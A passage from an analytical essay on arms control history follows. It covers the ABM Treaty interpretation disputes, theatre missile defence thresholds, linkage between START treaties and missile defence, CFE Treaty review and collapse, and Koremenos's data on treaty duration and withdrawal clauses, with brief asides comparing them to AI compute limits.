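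The day after the broadcast, Nitze called the legal question ambiguous in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a secret memo to McFarlane. In his account of the negotiating record, the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviet Union had resisted them. By 1985 the United States had the ambitious programme, and each government was defending an interpretation closer to the other's 1972 position. The Soviet slogan was that the treaty should be preserved "as signed in 1972". Podvig (2000) points out in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* that this overlooked the substantial changes of 1974.

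Nitze also warned that literal interpretation could help the Soviet Union. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outward, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia. But another agreed statement exempted radars that tracked objects in space, with no further condition. The accusation held only if one read that exemption in light of the whole treaty, as one did with Statement D under the narrow interpretation. The Soviet government later promised to dismantle the radar.

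Reagan's directive of 11 October, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one. It acknowledged that designing the programme this way had made it slower, more expensive and technically less certain. This is fairly good evidence that the definitions affected what the United States did, even while its government disputed their meaning. But the restraint was limited, since Nitze thought the narrow interpretation allowed the whole five-year, $26 billion research plan.

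Nitze's 1987 memo shows how hard it was to apply the broad interpretation to an actual weapon. The Pentagon wanted to add an interceptor to Delta 181, a space experiment planned for 1988. Article V banned testing the device in space if it was an ABM interceptor, and Article VI banned giving it the ability to stop strategic missiles if it was any other kind of missile. To avoid both bans, the Pentagon argued that the interceptor depended on other physical principles because it homed in on infrared and ultraviolet light instead of using radar. But the United States had been working on an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody had claimed then that the treaty exempted it. Nitze asked whether Washington would let the Soviet Union put new guidance on its existing Galosh interceptors and declare them free of the limits. He thought the common-sense answer was no. The commission had discussed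 such hybrid components in 1977 without reaching a conclusion, and the United States had chosen not to press the matter.

The narrow interpretation won in Washington. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told Congress that the new view made the treaty "a dead letter", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record of the Senate's 1972 debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that he found "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators had understood they were approving a ban on developing such systems. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the broad interpretation in his own study. Podvig gives most of the credit for the outcome to the Senate, which did not want presidents to change the meaning of treaties without its consent, and doubts that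 Moscow could have prevailed alone. The Clinton administration confirmed the narrow interpretation in July 1993.

Even the narrow interpretation had gaps. The Federation of American Scientists observed that "component" and "development" lacked precise definitions, and thought a physical measure would be easier to apply, such as whether a laser's mirror was more than two metres across. (Limits on AI training compute follow a similar approach.)

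### Theatre and strategic defences, 1993–1997

The next problem came from theatre defences, which the treaty did not limit. These protect troops and allies in one region from missiles of less than strategic range. After Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted better theatre defences. By then some theatre missiles flew farther than the old Soviet submarine missile. China's CSS-2, for instance, had a range of 3,500 kilometres. If 1,400 kilometres was enough to make a missile strategic, a defence against the CSS-2 was an ABM system. In 1993 a Pentagon review found that testing the army's new Theater High-Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) would break the treaty as the United States then understood it.

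Russia had also softened its position. In June 1992 Boris Yeltsin and President George H. W. Bush agreed to work on a joint global missile defence and to consider "possible changes to existing treaties". Clinton dropped that project and looked for a definition of restricted defences that would keep the treaty in place and allow THAAD.

In November 1993 the American side proposed a single test to the commission. An interceptor would count as an ABM weapon only if it had a demonstrated ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 reaches about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second.

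Russia replied early in 1994 that an interceptor might be able to stop strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. It proposed limiting the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres per second and the range of test targets to 3,500 kilometres. It also wanted limits on radars and on the number and location of interceptors. THAAD, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, would have met the speed limit, but two designs the US Navy was considering, both faster than 4 kilometres per second, would not. The United States offered to accept the speed limit for land-based interceptors and some naval ones if it could test faster naval interceptors up to six times a year. The two sides had not agreed by the end of 1994.

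In January 1995 the United States reversed its 1993 finding and unilaterally declared that THAAD complied with the treaty, then tested the system in April. Podvig argues that the talks over where to draw the line had weakened Russia's position. Without them, Moscow could have filed a formal complaint, but because it was already negotiating, it could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

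In May 1995, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. In November their negotiators postponed the argument about faster interceptors, and by June 1996 the treaty's commission had a text for slower ones. Russia then refused to sign that text without an agreement on faster interceptors, and the two sides called off a signing ceremony planned for 31 October. The presidents broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997, and on 26 September the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in New York.

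The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) automatically cleared a theatre defence if, in tests, its interceptor never exceeded 3 kilometres per second and its targets never exceeded 5 kilometres per second or a range of 3,500 kilometres. The commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same target limits to faster interceptors but gave them no automatic clearance. It also banned theatre interceptors in space. An orbiting weapon that could hit a short-range missile could hit a long-range one more easily, because the long-range missile spends more time above the atmosphere.

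Suppose the army raised THAAD's speed from 2.8 to 3.1 kilometres per second and tested both versions against a target with a speed of 4.8 kilometres per second and a range of 3,000 kilometres. The slower version would comply without any need to consult the secret 1978 criteria. The faster version would have to pass an American review under those criteria, and Russia could raise objections in the commission. The consequences would differ again if the army tested each version against a target moving at 6 kilometres per second.

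| | Interceptor at 2.8 km/s | Interceptor at 3.1 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Target at 4.8 km/s, range 3,000 km | Complies automatically | Its owner must judge whether it complies |
| Target at 6 km/s | Loses automatic clearance | Breaks the agreement |

An increase of 0.3 kilometres per second would hardly change the military threat to Russia, but it would move the weapon into a different legal category. American arms control experts made a related complaint about the limit on target speed. They argued that an interceptor that can hit a missile travelling at 5 kilometres per second doesn't become useless against one travelling at 7, because its performance declines gradually. They also thought "realistic threat" was a weaker standard than the treaty's, because it depended on whether a whole defence could stop enough missiles to undermine deterrence, whereas Article VI forbade giving even one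 theatre interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile.

The agreed speed thresholds suited American plans well. Five of the six main US theatre programmes were below 3 kilometres per second, and the United States cleared the sixth, a naval system just under 4.5, through its own review. Russia had proposed 3 kilometres per second as a maximum speed, but it became the line between slower and faster interceptors. Binding rules for the faster ones limited the targets used in tests and banned basing the interceptors in space, but only annual declarations of intent, which either side could change, covered their speed. In 1997 the parties declared that they had no plans for naval interceptors above 4.5 kilometres per second or for land- and air-based ones above 5.5, and no plans to test any of the faster interceptors against a ballistic target before April 1999. The Clinton administration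 denied that Russia had a veto over later systems, while some Russian observers believed that the United States needed Russia's agreement to deploy one.

None of this entered into force. Both statements were to take effect together with a memorandum that recognised Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors in the treaty. The Senate forced Clinton to promise to submit the memorandum for approval, and some senators hoped to use the debate to attack the treaty itself. Clinton decided to wait until the Russian parliament approved START II, the next treaty on offensive weapons, which it did in April 2000. He never submitted the memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association.

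### The American withdrawal

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Supporters of withdrawal argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from states such as North Korea and China. They also thought it wrong to base relations with a friendly Russia on mutual vulnerability. The Congressional Research Service had set out these arguments two years earlier. Before the withdrawal, the Russian government argued that changing the treaty would undermine nuclear arms control between the two countries. Russian officials also said Russia should stop cutting its missiles if the United States built a nationwide defence, but Russia agreed to further cuts in May 2002.

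Better definitions would not have settled the disagreement over the nationwide defence that Bush wanted, because Article I plainly prohibited it. The dispute of 1985 and the talks of the 1990s had concerned weapons whose status was unclear. Bush could ask Russia to amend the treaty or he could leave it. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

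An earlier episode suggests that the United States' desire to stay in the ABM Treaty mattered more than whether it had legal grounds to leave. In May 1972 the American delegation said that failure to agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years could justify withdrawal. The two governments reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed, and in the autumn of 1977 they reviewed the treaty and found no need to amend it.

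It is harder to say how long the definitions delayed the break. The United States had no nationwide defence ready to deploy in the 1980s, so it might not have deployed one even without a treaty. The definitions probably had more effect on testing, where Reagan admitted that they slowed his programme. They also made the eventual break public, because the United States had to give six months' notice of withdrawal before it could build the defence it wanted. Either government could drift away from the 1990 principles, by contrast, without announcing it.

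## START II and New START: clauses that tied one commitment to another

Moscow warned the United States in 1991 and again in 2000 that cuts in offensive weapons depended on the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. Each warning was a linkage clause, meant to make abandoning one commitment more damaging by putting a second at risk. In Fearon's model, the added damage from a breakdown should widen the range of terms both sides will accept, and so help an agreement outlast a shift in power.

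### When a link should deter

Suppose A is growing stronger and would gain *G* by abandoning a commitment. B threatens to abandon a second commitment in response, which would make A lose *L*. A thinks B will follow through with probability *q*. The threat should deter A only if *q* × *L* is greater than *G*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, A keeps its commitment as long as it thinks *q* is above one in three.

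*L* is easy to overestimate, because A is harmed only by what B would do differently once it was free. If a treaty stops B from building 1,000 missiles but B could afford only 200, the loss might fall from 30 to 6. A would then go ahead even if it were certain that B would carry out the threat.

A shift in power tends to change all three quantities in ways that weaken the link. As A's new capabilities improve, A gains more from being free of limits and fears B's weapons less. B also has more to fear from an unrestricted A, so its threat is harder to believe. A link can therefore deter A when the agreement is signed but fail to do so ten years later with the same wording, whether it ties missiles to missile defences or limits on AI to chip export controls. If B carries out the threat anyway, both commitments end instead of one.

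Washington and Moscow linked nuclear commitments at least four times between 1972 and 2010, but they never both accepted the link as an obligation.

| Link | Legal form | Trigger | Was it met? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty to offensive limits, 1972 | American statement during the negotiations | No fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years | Yes, in 1977 | The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty |
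| START I to the ABM Treaty, 1991 | Soviet statement during the negotiations | Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or a material breach of it | Yes, in June 2002 | Russia stayed in START I |
| START II to the ABM Treaty and the 1997 agreements, 2000 | Russian ratification law | American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or failure to ratify the 1997 agreements | Yes, both | START II never entered into force |
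| New START to missile defence, 2010 | Preamble, and a Russian statement at signature | An American build-up that threatened Russia's nuclear forces | Russia never invoked it | Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, citing Ukraine |

### The statements of 1972 and 1991

Gerard Smith made the American statement on 9 May 1972. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* records that he wanted the next talks to reduce threats to the survivability of each side's retaliatory forces. If the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years, his statement allowed Washington to leave the ABM Treaty but did not require it to. The threat was believable only if Washington preferred having no ABM Treaty to having one without those limits, and its decision to stay after the deadline suggests that it preferred to keep the treaty.

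In the 1980s the Soviet Union reversed the link and made offensive cuts depend on limits to missile defence. Soviet negotiators argued that an American missile defence would encourage the United States to strike first, according to PIR Center (2024), a Russian research organisation. The link made military sense because a defence matters more when it faces fewer missiles. A defence that can stop 100 warheads blocks 2 percent of a retaliation with 5,000 warheads, but 10 percent of one with 1,000.

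By June 1991 the Soviets had reduced their demand to a statement. They declared that START I could be "effective and viable" only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty, and that one side's withdrawal from that treaty would entitle the other to leave START I. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) reproduces this statement and the American reply. The Americans conceded that they could not restrict the Soviet right to withdraw but called the claim "without legal or military foundation". They added that the talks promised in the June 1990 joint statement could lead to significant changes in the ABM Treaty, or to its replacement. About a year after the two sides had defined strategic stability in that joint statement, the Americans were citing it as an opening to rewrite the treaty the Soviets were trying to protect.

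### Russia's ratification law of 2000

START II, which the two countries signed in January 1993, limited each side to 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one. The ban turned the 1990 aim of fewer warheads per missile into an exact rule. It burdened Russia more, because the United States kept most of its multiple warheads at sea. Boese (2002) explains in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* that many Russian politicians disliked the treaty but came to see it as leverage for saving the ABM Treaty.

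The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* gives the conditions the Duma attached. Article 2 of the resolution gave Russia the right to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Article 9 barred Russia from completing ratification until the United States had ratified the 1997 agreements on theatre missile defence and the ABM Treaty's successor states, along with a protocol giving Russia more time to scrap its missiles.

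These two provisions worked against each other. In Article 2, Russia threatened to withdraw from START II, but the treaty never took effect because Article 9 required the US Senate to approve the 1997 agreements first. This effectively let the ABM Treaty's opponents in the Senate decide whether Russia would ever have a treaty in force to withdraw from.

The law gave Russia many other grounds for withdrawing. It could leave if NATO put nuclear weapons in its new member states, if a third country built up its arsenal in a threatening way, or if economic or technical events made compliance impossible. Article 4 required the president to reconsider START II if the two sides had not concluded a further treaty by the end of 2003. A linkage clause has to promise to reward good behaviour as well as threaten to punish bad behaviour, but this law left Russia so many grounds for withdrawing that it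 could have left START II even if the United States had kept the ABM Treaty.

In June 1999, Clinton's government joined Russia in declaring the ABM Treaty fundamental to further offensive cuts and promised to help bring the 1997 agreements into force, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement Between the United States and the Russian Federation* (1999). But it rejected any formal link between the treaties, arguing that each improved both countries' security on its own, as the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* reports. During the Duma debate, Putin warned that if the United States destroyed the ABM Treaty, Russia would leave the whole system of agreements on strategic nuclear weapons.

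### June 2002

When the United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, Putin said the decision did not threaten Russia's security, and the White House welcomed his statement the same day. His statement made the 1991 threat very hard to carry out, because Russia could leave START I only by declaring that its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

Russia spent the six-month notice period negotiating a replacement for START II. According to Woolf's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2003), it wanted limits, definitions, counting rules and elimination rules like those in START I. The Moscow Treaty of 24 May 2002 instead set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for the end of 2012 and let each side choose its own mix of forces. Either party could leave on three months' notice, without citing any extraordinary event. The treaty also confirmed that START I remained in force, so Russia had given up its other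 threat three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect. The US administration told the Senate that the preamble's reference to earlier presidential statements implied no restrictions on defensive programmes.

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that the conditions for START II's entry into force no longer existed (text in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II*, 2002). Russia could not withdraw from a treaty that had never taken effect, so it renounced its one remaining obligation, a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The ministry complained that the United States had refused to ratify START II. The Senate had approved the original treaty in January 1996, but it had never approved the 1997 protocol.

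Nobody in Washington seemed surprised by the Russian declaration. That day, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote that work on missile defence silos in Alaska would start the next day and that he was confident no arms race would follow. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, denied that his government was retaliating, saying in remarks reported by Digges (2002) that the American defence existed "in virtual space, not in reality". A Russian military newspaper admitted that "Moscow was shutout in this match", in a translation given by STAR Site (2002), a Russian arms control website.

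### Why the threat failed

The main thing the George W. Bush administration stood to lose with START II was the ban on multiple warheads, since the Moscow Treaty had set a ceiling well below START II's 3,500 warheads. The administration put a low value on that ban. In 1992 the president's father had called missiles with multiple warheads "the most destabilizing strategic weapons", but ten years later a State Department spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. Digges reports that American officials worried much more about nuclear material leaking out of Russia.

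Officials who had just left one treaty had good reason to play down the loss of another, so their remarks alone prove little. Russia's finances are stronger evidence. Its ageing forces were likely to shrink with or without START II, to about 1,500 warheads within a decade according to estimates collected by the Congressional Research Service. Lev Rokhlin, a former chairman of the Duma's defence committee, calculated that Russia would need another 500 to 700 single-warhead missiles to reach the START II limit, at a cost of $40–50 billion. Even the more hopeful official plans fell below that limit. Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the Russian military aimed for 3,000 to 3,300 warheads by 2007 under the best economic conditions.

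Once it was free of START II, Russia had cheaper ways to help fill its quota under the Moscow Treaty. It could keep some old SS-18 heavy missiles in service for longer, and it could put several warheads on its new Topol-M, although Boese notes that START I would first require it to modify the missile and declare it a new type. Because dropping START II suited Russia, its threat to do so was quite believable, but Washington could also expect Russia to be tempted whatever happened to the ABM Treaty.

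Russia was ready to give up START II, which Washington could do without. Threatening to leave START I would have given Russia more leverage, because the Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own and the US government was relying on START I's inspections to check Russian reductions. But START I also capped American forces, which Russia could no longer match, and Russia stayed in it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

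Washington may also have underestimated the loss. Russia recovered and went on to develop the Sarmat heavy missile, which START II would have banned. Judged by the 1990 principles, the ban on multiple warheads was valuable to the United States, but much of that value would come years later, when Russia had the money to build missiles that carried them. Bush's officials were judging Russia as it was in 2002. A richer Russia might have abandoned START II anyway.

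### New START and missile defence

In New START's preamble, the two governments recognised that offensive and defensive weapons are related and that the relationship matters more as offensive weapons become fewer. They also stated that existing defences did not undermine either side's forces. The preamble did not limit defences, so Russia again issued its own statement, which the US Department of Defense (2010) published with the American reply.

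In its statement, Russia set two different standards. It first said that the treaty could be viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in quality or quantity. It then said that it could withdraw over a build-up that threatened its nuclear forces, which left Russia to judge when a defence had become a threat. The United States replied that it would continue improving and deploying its defences, announcing in advance that it would not meet the first standard. In a later statement to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), Russia objected only to a "substantial" increase in numbers.

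The 1991 link had a clearer trigger than the 2010 one, because withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was a public act with a date. By 2010 there was no treaty limit on missile defences for Russia to cite. The US fact sheet *Ballistic Missile Defense and New START Treaty* said that the statements were not part of the treaty, and that New START removed some old restrictions on launching targets for missile defence tests. Because the 2010 link was vague, Russia could tolerate American deployments without appearing to back down.

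### Links that spread a breakdown

Linking commitments can also let a dispute delay an agreement that has little to do with it. This happened with START II before the Duma wrote any conditions into law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Duma put off considering the treaty in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, then cancelled a debate set for 2 April 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. The delays deterred neither campaign, but they left Clinton only nine months in office to complete the bargain after the Duma's eventual vote, which he called "a critical step" in his *Statement on Russian State Duma Action on the START II Treaty* (2000).

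Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2023, when Russia suspended New START. Putin announced the suspension on 21 February and signed it into law a week later (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023). The Foreign Ministry blamed American hostility and escalation "in and around Ukraine" (translated in Meduza, *Russia's Foreign Ministry blames Washington for nuclear treaty suspension*, 2023). Russia wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks before it would resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia's 2010 statement had tied its right to withdraw to missile defence, but in 2023 Russia suspended the treaty instead, a step the treaty did not provide for.

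Washington valued New START more than it had valued START II. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the suspension irresponsible and offered to discuss strategic arms at any time, whatever else was happening in the world. But the United States had more at stake in Ukraine than in the treaty's inspections, so *q* × *L* was still smaller than *G*. Russia also announced the link a year into the war, too late to deter the decision to arm Ukraine. By then, Russia could only offer to restore the treaty if Washington reversed its policy.

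A link deters, then, only if the side that is growing stronger values the second commitment more than what it would gain by abandoning the first. The side making the threat must also be able to bear losing the second commitment. If the first dispute is worth more to both sides than the second commitment, the link should, in theory, spread the breakdown. Russia limited the spread in 2023. It withheld inspections, which Washington wanted, but promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

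## The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty: scheduled review after one side collapsed

In 2023, the year it suspended New START, Russia also left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), whose members had worked much harder than New START's to keep their treaty up to date. Twenty-two states signed the CFE in Paris on 19 November 1990. It gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal limits on tanks, artillery and other weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the treaty entered into force.

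The parties had provided for regular reviews and even for a state changing sides. If joint review can keep an agreement suited to a changed balance of power, it had a good chance of doing so here.

### Equal limits for two blocs

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) commits the parties to eliminating "disparities prejudicial to stability and security" and the ability to launch a surprise attack. These aims resemble the nuclear idea of removing the incentive to strike first, but the negotiators expressed them in numbers. They defined a tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn in a full circle.

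| Weapon | Each bloc, whole area | Any one state | Each bloc, central zone (active units) | Each bloc, flanks (active units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 7,500 | 4,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 11,250 | 5,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | no limit | no limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | no limit | no limit |

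The central zone covered Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Low Countries, where the two blocs' armies faced each other. Two larger zones surrounded it, each with higher limits. The flanks included Norway and the Leningrad military district in the north, and Turkey and the Caucasus in the south. They had separate limits so that neither bloc could move forces there after withdrawing them from the centre.

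The effect of these limits changed after one bloc collapsed. On 15 May 1992, eight former Soviet republics divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. Russia's share came to about 6,400 tanks, while NATO was still allowed 20,000. The treaty also listed the members of each group by name, so Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic stayed in the eastern group on paper after they joined NATO in 1999. When Slovakia joined in 2004, every country in the central zone belonged to NATO, and NATO members held both groups' allowances of 7,500 tanks. The rule therefore no longer balanced two opposing sides, although the new members' own ceilings kept the usable total well below 15,000.

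### The provisions for review

The treaty set up a Joint Consultative Group, where all the parties could discuss compliance, resolve ambiguities and update the lists of weapon types. The group could add a new type of tank to the list without amending the treaty. Every party had to approve and then ratify anything beyond a minor technical change.

A review conference was to meet 46 months after the treaty took effect and every five years after that. Any state could also call an extraordinary conference, which had to open within 15 days. The negotiators gave the example of a state announcing that it was leaving its group or joining the other one, but they did not foresee in 1990 that a whole alliance would dissolve.

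A meeting was therefore easy to call, but any member could block a change to the limits. If a review failed, the old limits stayed in force. A state that disliked them could either accept them or withdraw on 150 days' notice by invoking its supreme interests, a ground for withdrawal that the ABM Treaty also allowed.

### What review achieved, 1991–1999

The parties began revising the treaty before it was in force. The Soviet Union had transferred three army divisions to its navy and argued that the treaty did not cover their equipment. It agreed to equivalent cuts at an extraordinary conference in Vienna in June 1991. Another conference, in Oslo a year later, brought the Soviet successor states into the treaty. By the mid-1990s the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, although some of that equipment would have been scrapped anyway as the Cold War armies shrank.

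The flank limits, which covered the North Caucasus, were harder to settle. From 1993 Russia asked the other parties to drop them, and in December 1994 it went to war in Chechnya, which is in that region. Russia was still over the limits when the deadline for meeting them passed in November 1995. The first review conference took place in Vienna from 15 to 31 May 1996, according to Tractatenblad, the treaty series of the Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's official documents. The parties reached a settlement on the last day.

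The treaty parties agreed to apply the old flank limits to a smaller zone and set higher limits for Russian forces in the original one. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996), Russia had until 31 May 1999 to reduce its forces in the border areas from 1,897 tanks to 1,800, from 4,397 armoured vehicles to 3,700, and from 2,422 artillery pieces to 2,400. Slocombe, a senior US defence official, told the Senate that, in return, the regions taken out of the zone would be subject to new constraints and extra verification.

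The change responded to new circumstances, but it also rewarded a state for breaking the rule. Russia's neighbours had reason to worry that it would disadvantage them. Ukraine attached a statement that the new terms would "in no way affect" its rights and obligations under the 1992 division of the Soviet allowance (Overheid.nl, *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation*, 1997).

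In a document published by the Acronym Institute, American officials warned that unless every party approved the settlement by 15 May 1997, it would be open to review again and the flank dispute might spill into wider talks. The US Senate approved the settlement on 14 May, and it entered into force the next day, according to *States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1997).

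The wider talks, which were about the blocs themselves, also grew out of the 1996 conference, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Act of CFE* (1999) shows. In Lisbon that December, the parties agreed on the scope of the talks, and they took a further decision in the Joint Consultative Group in July 1997. On 19 November 1999, in Istanbul, thirty states signed an agreement to adapt the treaty. The agreement's third article, in Tractatenblad (2001), deletes the definition of the two groups. Instead, each country would have a national ceiling on its own weapons and a territorial ceiling on the ground equipment on its soil, whoever owned it. Other European states could join if all thirty parties agreed.

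The adaptation addressed the main flaw exposed by the collapse of the Warsaw Pact. It came nine years after the original treaty was signed, and most of the work was done while Russia was weak and NATO was well below its ceilings. NATO governments could give up the bloc limits without losing much militarily, so the success is weak evidence of whether review works when a party must give up something important.

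### The adapted treaty stalls

The adaptation agreement could take effect only when all thirty states had ratified it, and this time there was no deadline. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan completed ratification, but no NATO member did.

Russia made several promises in Istanbul alongside the agreement, and NATO governments decided not to ratify it until Russia had kept them. Russia agreed to close two of its four bases in Georgia by mid-2001 and negotiate about the others. It also agreed to remove its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001 and all its troops by the end of 2002.

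The link had some effect. Russia removed its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova on time and handed over its last two acknowledged bases in Georgia in 2007. But the status of a third base, at Gudauta in the breakaway region of Abkhazia, remained in dispute, and more than a thousand Russian soldiers stayed in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, where they guarded a large ammunition store and served as peacekeepers.

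The third review conference, in 2006, ended without an agreed document. Russia called an extraordinary conference in June 2007, which also failed, and the following month Putin signed a decree suspending Russian participation. The treaty contains no right to suspend, but Russia waited the 150 days required for withdrawal and stopped applying the treaty on 12 December 2007. In 2011 NATO members stopped sharing treaty data with Russia. Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015 and the treaty itself on 7 November 2023. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty.

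### Who broke the bargain

Russia argued that the Istanbul promises were political commitments to Georgia and Moldova, and that NATO had no right to make them a condition of ratification. It also said that NATO had used enlargement to get around the bloc limits, and that by admitting the Baltic states, which were not parties to the treaty, NATO had acquired territory on Russia's border where no limits applied. Russia objected to American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania too. When it left the treaty in 2023, it also cited Finland's accession to NATO and Sweden's application to join.

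NATO governments replied that Russia had made the promises at the conference where it signed the adaptation agreement, and that the promises were part of the same bargain. The preamble to the adapted treaty, also in Tractatenblad, takes note of the political commitments. NATO governments also argued that no state should have to accept foreign troops against its will. In 2023 they said they could not go on observing a treaty that Russia ignored while fighting a war in Ukraine.

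NATO had the better legal case on Moldova, even without the commitments made at Istanbul. The 1990 treaty already barred a state from stationing forces on another's territory without that state's agreement, and Russia had accepted this rule when it took on the Soviet Union's obligations. Russia had also exceeded its flank limits for a second time in 1999, during another war in Chechnya. The Acronym Institute notes that the Istanbul documents include Russia's promise to return to the agreed levels.

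Russia's complaint about the Baltic states is harder to dismiss. The original treaty had no procedure for new members, so Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could accept limits only under the adapted one. NATO governments refused to ratify the adapted treaty, which kept in force the arrangement that Russia found most threatening. They held up new limits for the whole continent because of a Russian force in Moldova that was a serious matter for Moldova but too small to change the balance in Europe.

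The review bodies could only discuss these issues, not decide them. The old treaty remained in force whenever talks failed, so NATO members could wait without losing much, but Russia became less willing to wait as it recovered its strength. This is the commitment problem with the roles partly reversed. The terms dated from a time of greater Soviet power, and Russia sought to change them while it was weak, then walked away from the treaty once it was stronger.

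### Two other records of joint review

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had a narrower job and did it well for about ten years. American and Russian officials were to meet at least twice a year to settle procedural questions, such as how many missile tests each side would share flight data on. They could adjust technical rules without going back to their legislatures for approval. They had less success with a Russian complaint that the United States had converted some of its submarine launchers and bombers in ways that could be reversed, which affected how many weapons counted under the limits.

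The commission last met in October 2021. In November 2022 Russia called off a session in Cairo the day before it was due to start, and three months later Russia suspended the treaty. The commission could resolve disagreements only while both governments wanted to keep talking, so it could not help once one of them wanted to use the talks as leverage.

The naval treaties between the world wars worked differently because they had an end date. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of 315,000 tons for its battleships and battlecruisers, 60 percent of the 525,000 tons that Britain and the United States were each allowed. The treaty would run until at least the end of 1936, and a party that wanted to leave then had to give two years' notice. In London in 1930, the three powers extended the limits to smaller warships and agreed to hold another conference in 1935.

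Japan was growing stronger, and many of its naval officers resented the lower ratio. It gave notice in December 1934, demanded equal limits at the next London conference and walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused. Japan already wanted a larger navy, but the end date let its officers plan for a time when they could lawfully build one. It also probably helped hold Japan to the battleship limits until then. Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size, in November 1937, ten months after the limits expired.

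The naval limits would end if talks failed, which suited Japan, but the CFE limits would stay in place, which suited NATO. Whoever writes a review clause therefore also decides which parties can let the review fail without being harmed.

### What Koremenos's treaty data show

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has studied clauses of this kind in a much larger set of agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged which problems each agreement faced, such as unforeseen events that could change who gained from it. A separate group recorded the agreement's clauses, so that judgments about the problems could not influence the record.

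Most of these agreements allow for change. The typical one has an end date, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 70 percent of the sample have withdrawal provisions and 19 percent have escape clauses, which let a state set aside an obligation temporarily without leaving the agreement. An agreement can have both. Only 13 of the 234 have no end date, no escape clause and no way to withdraw.

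The main statistical result of *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) is that states choose an end date for an agreement more often when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less often when doing so is costly.

*Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos, 2002) uses the example of coffee to explain how renegotiation can help. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They settled on an agreement of limited duration. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. This resembles the problem of a fixed share between a rising and a declining power, and repeated bargaining solved it for more than twenty years. However, the producers had help from the United States, a major importer,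 which supported the scheme because it feared economic collapse among its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War.

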